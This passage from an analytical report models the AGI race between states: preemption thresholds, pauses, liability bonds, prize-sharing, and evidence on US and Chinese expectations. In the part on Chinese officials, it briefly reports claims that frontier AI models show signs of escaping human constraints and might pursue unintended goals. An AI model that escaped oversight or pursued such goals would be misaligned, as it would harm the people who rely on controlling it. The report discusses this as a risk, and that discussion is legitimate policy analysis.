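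Correcting the mistake about Germany did not stop the Manhattan Project, because by then it had other purposes and finishing it cost much less than starting again. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining had gone. But most of the plants already existed, the United States was still at war with Japan, and Groves regarded the Soviet Union as a future enemy. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior adviser to Roosevelt, warned of the political consequences if so much money produced nothing. Germany surrendered in May, and the first test took place on 16 July.

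The German scientists had made the opposite mistake, assuming that if they could not build a bomb during the war, nobody else could. Ten of them were in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house, when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August. Hidden microphones recorded Heisenberg at first refusing to believe the news.

The Soviet Union knew far more about its rival. Its spies obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, and in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov warned Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, a sign that the work had become secret. Yet the main Soviet laboratory, set up in 1943, still had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1944. Soviet leaders knew that a rival believed in the bomb, but the historian David Holloway argues that they did not grasp its importance themselves until Hiroshima.

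On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, less than two months after the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to take as long as 20 years.

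The Manhattan Project shows that fear of a rival can start a programme even when the rival is a sceptic, but it is weaker evidence about how much harm the mistake did. In the adoption example, a believer who knew its rival was a sceptic would have waited. The United States might well have built the bomb quickly even if it had known about Germany's 1942 decision, because it was fighting a world war and the bomb would be valuable even if Germany had none. The war also set a deadline, so the German sceptics only had to think that a bomb would arrive too late, not that it was impossible. No such deadline applies to AGI in peacetime.

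The American monopoly on the bomb also lasted four years, whereas some models of an AGI race assume that the first state to succeed keeps its lead forever. Secrecy would work differently too, because companies sell AI systems to the public. Each government can therefore see much of what the other side's technology can do, although it can't see the most advanced unreleased systems. Finally, AGI may arrive without an event like Hiroshima, which showed at once that the bomb worked, so a sceptic could remain unconvinced long after the leading state had begun to benefit.

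## Whether a shared catastrophe makes rivals wait

An atomic bomb mainly endangers its target, but an AGI that its builders could not control might endanger everyone, including the state that deployed it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, uses this contrast to argue that two states might each pause out of self-interest. In Tan's model, by contrast, rivals who fear being beaten deploy at the same point no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

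### Why the loss drops out

Two states can each pay a cost, I, to deploy an AGI worth V. The system turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, both states lose D, whichever of them deployed it. Their average payoffs are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower cannot escape the catastrophe by staying out, so the term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs. Tan finds the preemption threshold by setting L equal to F. The shared term cancels, which leaves

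V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the follower gets no share, deployment costs 10, each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The rivals then deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, and they would deploy at the same prize value if each stood to lose 1,000.

A leader that only wanted to avoid an expected loss would wait until the prize was worth 37.5, where L reaches zero. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and wait until the prize was worth 62.5.

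| Prize | L (leading) | F (following) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| 30 | −6 | −20 | −26 |
| 37.5 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 62.5 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". A state in this range deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys instead. In the adoption example, rent equalization removed the leader's advantage but left both firms with a gain. Here it leaves each state with an expected loss of 20, although each would have got zero if neither had deployed.

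If the damage from the catastrophe would be 1,000, the leader's break-even point rises to 262.5 while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. The range in which states deploy at a loss is then ten times as wide. States deploy no earlier than before, but the same decision does far more harm.

Tan contrasts this result with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back keeps the peace and gets roughly zero. Setting L equal to zero rather than to F keeps D in the equation, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan's nuclear threshold has the same formula as the AGI leader's break-even point when the follower gets no share. The only difference is that a state that waits in the AGI case sees its rival deploy, while in the nuclear case nothing happens to it.

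### When each side thinks itself safer

D does not cancel if a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, because it replaces the rival's more dangerous system with a less dangerous one. With no share for the follower, the threshold becomes

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

If a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 0. The state would accept a loss of 10 to deploy a system with no value to it, to keep its rival from deploying a less safe one. A larger catastrophe now makes states deploy earlier, so those that fear it most may hurry the most. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's, Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's explanations of why their companies are in the race.

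Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. The premium also works in reverse, so a state that put its own safety at 70 per cent and its rival's at 80 per cent would hold back until the prize was worth 28.6.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It might convince both states that D is larger than they thought. That would not change the threshold if they considered themselves equally safe, and would lower it if each considered itself safer than the other. Tan expects a disaster to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

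### Liability and prize-sharing

One way to change the payoffs is to penalize only the leader if its system proves unsafe. The penalty appears in L but not in F, so it does not cancel. In the example, a penalty of 200, twice the loss to each state, raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the planner's threshold.

Nobody could collect this penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up the money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no developer or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still delay deployment.

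The sum may not need to be as large as Tan's formula implies. The formula assumes that a developer pays the penalty only when the system proves unsafe, which happens 20 per cent of the time in the example. If deploying without a certificate always meant forfeiting the bond, a bond of 40 would deter the developer just as much. The harder problem is that rival governments would have to trust a third party to hold the money.

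The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan suggests a treaty version of the windfall clause, a proposal for redistributing very large profits from AI. Giving the follower 40 per cent again raises the threshold to 62.5, and giving it half removes any reason for either state to go first. Sharing also leaves both states better off than liability does, because at the new threshold they expect to break even, whereas under the penalty each still expects to lose 20.

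A small share has much less effect. If the follower gets 25 per cent, states deploy at a loss when the prize is between 25 and 50, a range just as wide as before. The promise to share is also hard to believe under Tan's assumptions, because if the winner gains permanent dominance over the loser, nobody can make it hand over 40 per cent of the prize afterwards. Sharing is more credible if the follower acquires its share before anyone deploys, for example by owning part of a joint project.

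### Whether the rival would deploy now

Setting L equal to F compares deploying now with being beaten now, but leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys yet. With a prize of 30, deploying now yields −6 and being beaten now yields −20, so a state that is certain its rival is about to deploy should deploy first. But if it knows that its rival is years from deploying, it can continue its safety research and deploy when the chance of safety reaches 95 per cent, which yields 13.5.

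Tan assumes that the chance of safety, π, rises with research time, τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If the first eight years of research bring that chance to 80 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes almost seven more. With a constant prize of 30 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a state without a rival would do best to wait about nine more years if the catastrophe meant a loss of 100, and almost 20 if it meant a loss of 1,000.

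Most states would be between these extremes, unsure whether their rival will move first. Suppose the prize is 30, and a state that waits will either reach 95 per cent safety or be beaten by a system that is 80 per cent safe. Ignoring discounting, it should deploy now only if it thinks the chance of being beaten is above 58 per cent. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, that figure rises to 92 per cent. D stops affecting the decision only when the state is certain of being beaten.

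Tan concedes much of this when discussing verification. If monitoring could reliably confirm that a rival could not deploy for a long time, Tan writes, the leading state could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. Tan warns that monitoring could also provoke a late sprint by a state that learns it is losing, and so recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing. The model belongs to the tradition of Pindyck's factory, but its thresholds come only from payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves it to later research to value the option to wait.

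A believer is similarly reassured if it knows its rival is a sceptic. Suppose the sceptic agrees that the prize will be worth 30 but thinks it will arrive 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the prize is worth 6.7 to the sceptic today, well below the 12.5 at which it would want to lead. Even if its safety research keeps pace with the believer's, the sceptic will not want to lead for almost nine years. In that time, the believer can raise the chance of safety from 80 to 95 per cent, which also reduces the sceptic's expected loss from 20 to 5.

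Milder doubt gives much less protection. A sceptic that expected the prize in 20 years would be ready to lead in little more than a year. The believer's patience also depends on the sceptic continuing to doubt.

### When a pause can hold

In Tan's example, a mutual pause would be stable at any prize below 37.5, because a state would get zero by keeping to it and would expect a loss by breaking it. In the range where Tan predicts a race, both states could therefore also hold back, much as the two firms in the adoption example could either race or wait together.

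| Prize | If the rival will hold back | If the rival is about to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Hold back | Deploy |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Deploy, although a mutual pause would be better for both | Deploy |
| Above 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy |

In this example, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, only when the prize is between 37.5 and 62.5. In that range, each state does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When the prize is between 12.5 and 37.5, the race is a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the other does.

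If we ignore the cost of deployment, a pause is stable when the probability of catastrophe is above V / (V + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the risk has to exceed 10 per cent. If it would be only as bad as winning would be good, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this condition, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused, but it does affect how much a state has to trust its rival before pausing.

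Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division in a game where two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one, and equal strategies give equal chances. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. Mutual care is then an equilibrium if

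c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3, the cost has to exceed 20. Suppose it is 30. If a country's rival is careful, the country gets 50 by being careful and 40 by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 0 by being careful and 20 by accelerating. In this second case the country bears the cost whatever it does, so the cost cancels, as it does for Tan.

The two models therefore give the same result when a rival is certain to race, but Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, while Abraham and colleagues let each country's restraint depend on the other's. A larger shared cost also means that a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. With these numbers, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than 20/c, where c is the shared cost. This threshold is 67 per cent at a cost of 30 and 20 per cent at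 a cost of 100.

Tan's defence is that the race is already under way. This seems too weak to support the conclusion, because a rival that is spending heavily on research may still be years from a system it could deploy, or may be willing to stop if others do.

Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn smaller returns until it does, so expectations about timing matter. Suppose the cost is only 10, too low to support restraint in the single-round game, but against a careful rival, developing carefully earns 1 more per round than accelerating. Mutual care is then an equilibrium if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 9 per cent. With yearly rounds, this is an average wait of more than 11 years.

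By this calculation, two countries that expected AGI in 20 years could both be careful, but they would race if they expected it in three. The result reverses if acceleration earns more than caution before AGI arrives, as it might for a country selling AI products. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same expectations, and mention differing perceptions as a possible extension.

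### When caution pays even against a racer

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, restraint can be worthwhile even if the rival is certain to race. A state that "pauses" develops its system more slowly, with maximum safety, and can still win. Winning safely is worth 1, and both states lose C if the system is uncontrolled. The chance of this catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

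Consider two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest, with the model's uncertainty parameter, σ, at 0.1. Solving the equations gives three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A state can gain by pausing while its rival races, because the slower state still wins 18 per cent of the time, and then wins safely. The chance of catastrophe is 12.3 per cent if one state pauses and 15 per cent if both race. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that holds back is certain to lose and faces the same danger as before, so it gains nothing. Greater uncertainty about who will win also favours caution, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances of winning by less. With σ at 0.2, the two boundaries fall to about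 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead can produce a different outcome, in which the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The stronger state prefers safety because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state accepts the extra risk because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A believer far ahead of its rival might therefore pause while the rival races, if the rival also wants the prize.

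These figures depend on each state choosing once, at the start, without being able to see the other's choice and respond. The model therefore shows when a pause would be stable, but not how two states already racing could arrange one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models sabotage rather than speed. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the basic game both choose to sabotage each other. Repeating the game or adding preemptive strikes and destabilizing new weapons makes the competition worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. This finding agrees with Abraham and colleagues on the effect of shared danger, although the sabotage in Root's model is a form of preventive attack.

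### What happens if rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what would let rivals stop together.

The two firms both start at full speed, and each can stop permanently. Further progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped.

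If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race must end by the time the yearly risk of disaster equals the percentage by which another year's progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see it and, with no one left to outrun, will prefer to stop too. Greater danger can shorten a race that has already begun. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, doubling the risk moves the latest stopping date from about year 3.5 to about year 1.7.

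Slow detection can undo this result. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other is a type that would never stop. In a version where both would always prefer a joint stop, low trust makes every equilibrium a race to disaster, while moderate trust also allows an immediate stop.

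Faster detection does not always help, because a firm also loses less by waiting until it has seen its rival stop. If both wait for the other, they are in a war of attrition. At moderate levels of trust, the equilibrium in which both stop at once can therefore disappear as monitoring improves, then return as it improves further.

States might find it easier to slow down if they could speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A firm can therefore keep pace with safety research and return to full speed if its rival pulls ahead.

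Suppose a year's progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the yearly risk of catastrophe is the same however far the leader is beyond the safe level. If that risk is below 5 per cent, the firms cannot sustain restraint, which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both restraint and a permanent race are equilibria. Above 10 per cent, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

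Hidden progress matters most between those two levels. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and a yearly risk of 7.5 per cent, solving Fudenberg and Koh's equations shows that restraint can survive even if each firm's progress stays hidden for up to about six years. At a risk of 5.5 per cent, the limit is about one year. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks away build too large a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by giving outside evaluators access to unreleased systems. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but each government would have to let the other learn about its most advanced work.

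## What the United States and China appear to expect

The models take each side's expectations as given, but outsiders have to infer real governments' expectations from speeches, plans and spending. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong about what it can do.

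Expecting AGI soon is also different from racing to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state is racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would let one state dominate the others, a state's security depends on who gets that power, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Only the first is about when AGI could arrive, so a government could accept it, reject the second, and see no reason to hurry.

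### American companies, officials and the president

The leading American AI companies most clearly expect the payoff to arrive soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collected forecasts their chief executives had made by 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Such forecasts also help companies raise money and resist regulation, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

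The companies' later reports are stronger. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. That month, scientists from both companies joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an ever faster pace. They urged governments to act, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. The company scientists were probably sincere, since they were inviting government intervention in their own industry.

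The spending is also consistent with expecting AGI. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) cites Stargate, an American plan to spend $500 billion on computing capacity. But data centres also earn money from today's AI products, so a company could build them without expecting AGI.

Government bodies are less consistent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race". Yet the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that Washington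 has not consistently behaved like a racer. A government convinced that AGI was three years away would be very unlikely to sell its only serious rival the chips to build it. The United States has since tightened its chip restrictions, just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

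The think tank RAND, which takes seriously the prospect of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has advised the government not to bet on any one forecast. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND proposes spending money now on safety research, monitoring AI at home and abroad, and emergency plans, because nobody knows what path AI will take. This is an argument from option value.

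In his public statements, Trump stresses winning but says little about when the payoff will arrive. His message in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, he and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House also said that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Because the term may just be a new name for AI, Trump's later use of it doesn't show that he expects machines to surpass people.

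In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day, he said that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). None of these statements includes a date for AGI, and a president who thought AI was simply the most important industry of the next 30 years could have made all of them.

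The United States can act as a believer even if its president isn't one, because its companies spend without waiting for a government decision. If the irreversible move is a large private effort to build AGI, believers have already made it. A crash programme run by the state would need an order from the president, who has not said when he expects the payoff.

### Chinese officials and laboratories

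China's official plans set dates for many goals, but not for AGI. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 per cent of their potential users by the same year. A government could adopt these targets whether it expected AGI in 2030 or did not expect it at all.

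Official Chinese writing does treat runaway AI progress as possible. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the pen name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

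The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the export controls of "individual countries". The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". But the warning was deliberate, since *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter version published on *Qiushi*'s website eleven days later, repeats it word for word. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, emergency plans and firm human control, while leaving industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown or suggest when an intelligence explosion might happen.

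Beijing's latest AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. But Thorbecke also reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. A government that suspects that a rival's forecasts are a trick has a reason not to revise its own forecasts in response, which helps explain how open disagreement could last.

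The two countries may also mean different things by AGI. In *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, an interview by Peng Fei in the Chinese state press, the AI researcher Zeng Yi describes AGI as an information-processing tool with wide uses that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Zeng describes superintelligence as almost a living thing that people could hardly understand or control. Peng observes that people discuss AGI with enthusiasm and superintelligence with great misgivings. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very good tool can expect it soon without expecting it to decide who dominates the world. In the terms of the growth example, this person is a believer about the start date but a sceptic about growth.

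China's laboratory leaders seem to be in roughly that position, though their views may be shifting. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs concludes from such statements that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Zeng's distinction.

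The evidence for calling China a sceptic is weaker than it looks. Its government has said very little about when AGI might arrive, and has not said that it is far away. The views of Chinese companies are closer to the believers' position than the government's plans are.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing the United States to superintelligence. At least in public, it neither talks nor behaves as if it were, and there is much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States created almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Some of them may believe it, but others, particularly in the technology industry, benefit from it because the fear of losing to China is a good argument against regulation.

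Chinese companies' openness supports this view. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the full weights of leading models, the numbers that let anyone with enough computers run a copy. This is the opposite of the wartime silence in American physics journals. A state that thought the first AGI would bring permanent dominance would probably stop its companies from publishing.

The best argument on the other side is based on how fast these companies are moving. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek followed with another strong model in August. Publishing weights can be a way to compete, and Zhou argues that it undermines the American companies that charge for access to closed models. A company slightly behind loses little by giving away a model that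 will soon be out of date, and it could stop publishing weights once it had something decisive. Companies' openness also isn't evidence of what a government or an army may be doing in secret. Official language has changed too, and the *Qiushi* essay appeared after Rendall and colleagues wrote their paper.

These points show that China is competing hard and could start racing quickly, but not that its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. Companies in a crowded market would release better models every few months even if China's leaders had no interest in AGI. Hidden programmes are possible, but they are possible in any country, so this isn't evidence about China in particular. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues seem right about China's conduct, but that conduct doesn't show that China expects AGI late.

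### Four reasons to hold back

In the example from the start of the report, a lead that begins to produce benefits in three years and lasts for ten is worth 468 today, and a crash programme costs 200. A state that accepts these figures starts the programme, but changing any one of them can lead it to decide against starting.

| Why the state holds back | What changes in the example | Value of starting | Cost of starting |
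|---|---|---|---|
| It expects AGI late | The payoff begins in 20 years | 86 | 200 |
| It plans to follow cheaply | It expects any lead to last only two years | 134 | 200 |
| It lacks chips | Scarce chips make the programme dearer | 468 | 500 |
| It fears the technology | There is a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 instead of winning | 174 | 200 |

An outsider would see the same inaction in all four cases, although three of the four states expect the payoff in three years. The outsider could tell the cases apart only by watching how each state reacts when something changes.

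A state that expects AGI late is in the position of the sceptic in the start-date example, playing a preemption game that it does not yet want to lead. The theory predicts that its rival can take its time, and that the sceptic will hurry only once its view of the technology changes. Extra chips would make little difference to such a state, because it would use them mainly to run AI in factories, offices and phones, not to train ever larger models. How a state divides its computing power between using AI and advancing it is therefore a telling sign of when it expects AGI. China's "AI Plus" targets suggest an emphasis on use, but they set goals for the economy and do not show how the leading laboratories spend their computing time.

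Following cheaply fits a waiting game with a second-mover advantage. In the adoption example, suppose one firm can copy the technology for less once the other has bought it. A saving of just over a quarter of the price is enough to make following better than leading at every date, so the firms no longer race. If copying costs half the price, neither of two such firms wants to go first before year 27.7, whereas they would otherwise race in year 5.8. In practice, a believer that values leading more may go first anyway, and the other firm then copies it soon afterwards.

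A state with this plan would stay close behind the leader and keep its researchers and data centres ready, which a sceptic would have less reason to do. The best test is what happens when copying gets harder, for instance because American companies stop releasing their best models. A state that had relied on cheap copying would have to start expensive research of its own or accept falling behind. Zhou says that China's low-cost models cost a small fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones. That makes them look like the work of a follower, but a low price does not show that a model was cheap to develop or that its developers copied anyone.

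If a lack of chips is holding China back, the Chinese state is a believer playing a preemption game between unequal rivals, with costs too high for it to want to lead. It would put all the computing power it could get into its most advanced models, try to make its own chips, and speed up as soon as the shortage eased. The United States has created something close to an experiment by allowing some H200 sales and later tightening the rules again. If chips are the obstacle, the size of China's largest training runs should rise and fall with these decisions, after some delay.

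Zhou reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI's growth, which casts some doubt on this explanation. Zhou also lists China's energy-rich regions among the places where new data centres are clustering. But the industry view is about AI worldwide, and Chinese companies face export controls that most of their competitors do not.

States that fear the technology face the coordination game that arises when a catastrophe would hit both sides. The state in the last row of the table holds back only if its rival might do so too. If the rival is certain to build an equally dangerous system, the shared loss cancels, as in Tan's model, and the state goes ahead because starting its own programme is worth 374. A state in this position should therefore be willing to let inspectors into its own laboratories in return for the same access abroad.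 Such access would be of little use to a state that simply thought AGI was far off.

China has not yet gone that far in public. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Escapes Control?*, another commentary from *Qiushi*'s website, treats loss of control as a real risk but insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. Qing Yuan suggests that rival countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The channel for AI incidents could help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either side builds. So far, fear seems to have affected China's rules for AI more than the pace of its development. Fear does not necessarily slow development, since some of the American companies' own scientists describe the danger in similar terms and the companies keep building.

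More than one explanation can be true at once, and people in the same country can have different reasons. A Chinese laboratory may expect an early payoff but lack chips, while the ministry that regulates it is content to follow. A shortage of chips and a preference for following are especially hard to tell apart, because both lead to efficient models a few months after the American ones. A large and lasting increase in the supply of chips would help to distinguish them. A laboratory that had only lacked chips would try to overtake the leader, while one that preferred to follow would use the chips to serve more customers and stay a few months behind.

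## Which combination of expectations is most dangerous

Two states' expectations can combine in four ways: both expect AGI soon, neither does, only the front-runner does, or only the laggard does. The front-runner is the state with the more advanced AI, and the laggard is its rival.

We should distinguish four dangers, because a combination of expectations that reduces one may increase another. The first state to deploy AGI may have had too little time to make it safe. One state may launch a preventive attack on the other. A state that had doubted AGI may start a crash programme when its rival is already close. Or one state may gain lasting dominance over the other.

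The comparison assumes that AGI arrives within a decade or so. If it doesn't, nobody will gain dominance through it, but two rivals who both expect it to could still race or even fight over it.

### Why a promise may not prevent an attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon started from this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why states sometimes fail to reach a settlement. One reason is that they can't see each other's strength and have an incentive to bluff. This problem may be severe with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win.

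Fearon's other main reason for war is the commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Suppose two states share something that yields 5 a year, which is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and a war would cost each 10. The expected value of fighting is therefore 40 for each state, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

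Now suppose the front-runner is about to build AGI, which would cut the laggard's chance of winning to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth nothing to the laggard, so the front-runner could keep everything. To avoid a war now, the front-runner would promise the laggard a permanent share worth 45, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had AGI. It can hand over only the income that arrives before then. If AGI is one year away, the laggard can expect about 5 from peace and 40 from war.

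Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* traced breakdowns of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, a year of peace brings the laggard at most 5 in income. Putting off the war costs it 2 in interest on its 40, which leaves 3 to make up for the fall in what fighting is worth. The front-runner can therefore buy peace only if the laggard's chance of winning falls by no more than 3 percentage points a year, so a fall from 50 to 10 per cent would have to take more than 13 years. Postponing a sudden change doesn't help, because the laggard can wait and attack just before it.

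*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines how such pressures would apply to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever develops it first.

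These beliefs are separate from beliefs about when AGI will arrive. A government that expects AGI in three years, but thinks armies and industries will need 15 more years to absorb it, has little reason to attack. One that expects a sudden jump in 20 years may eventually have a strong reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. In a war to preserve a monopoly, the attacker is the front-runner, which already has AGI and expects its rival to catch up. The United States was in that position with the atomic bomb for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme, which fits the low estimate but is only one case.

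Nuclear weapons are a large part of why war seems unlikely. If a war would do 50 worth of damage to the laggard instead of 10, fighting would be worth nothing to it even today, and it would accept a sudden decline. Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also doubts that AGI would shift the balance so far. A state with AGI could not be confident of destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because it could never test the attack under real conditions, so it could not safely invade. Fearon seems right about what AGI could do, but a frightened government might not believe this in time to avoid war.

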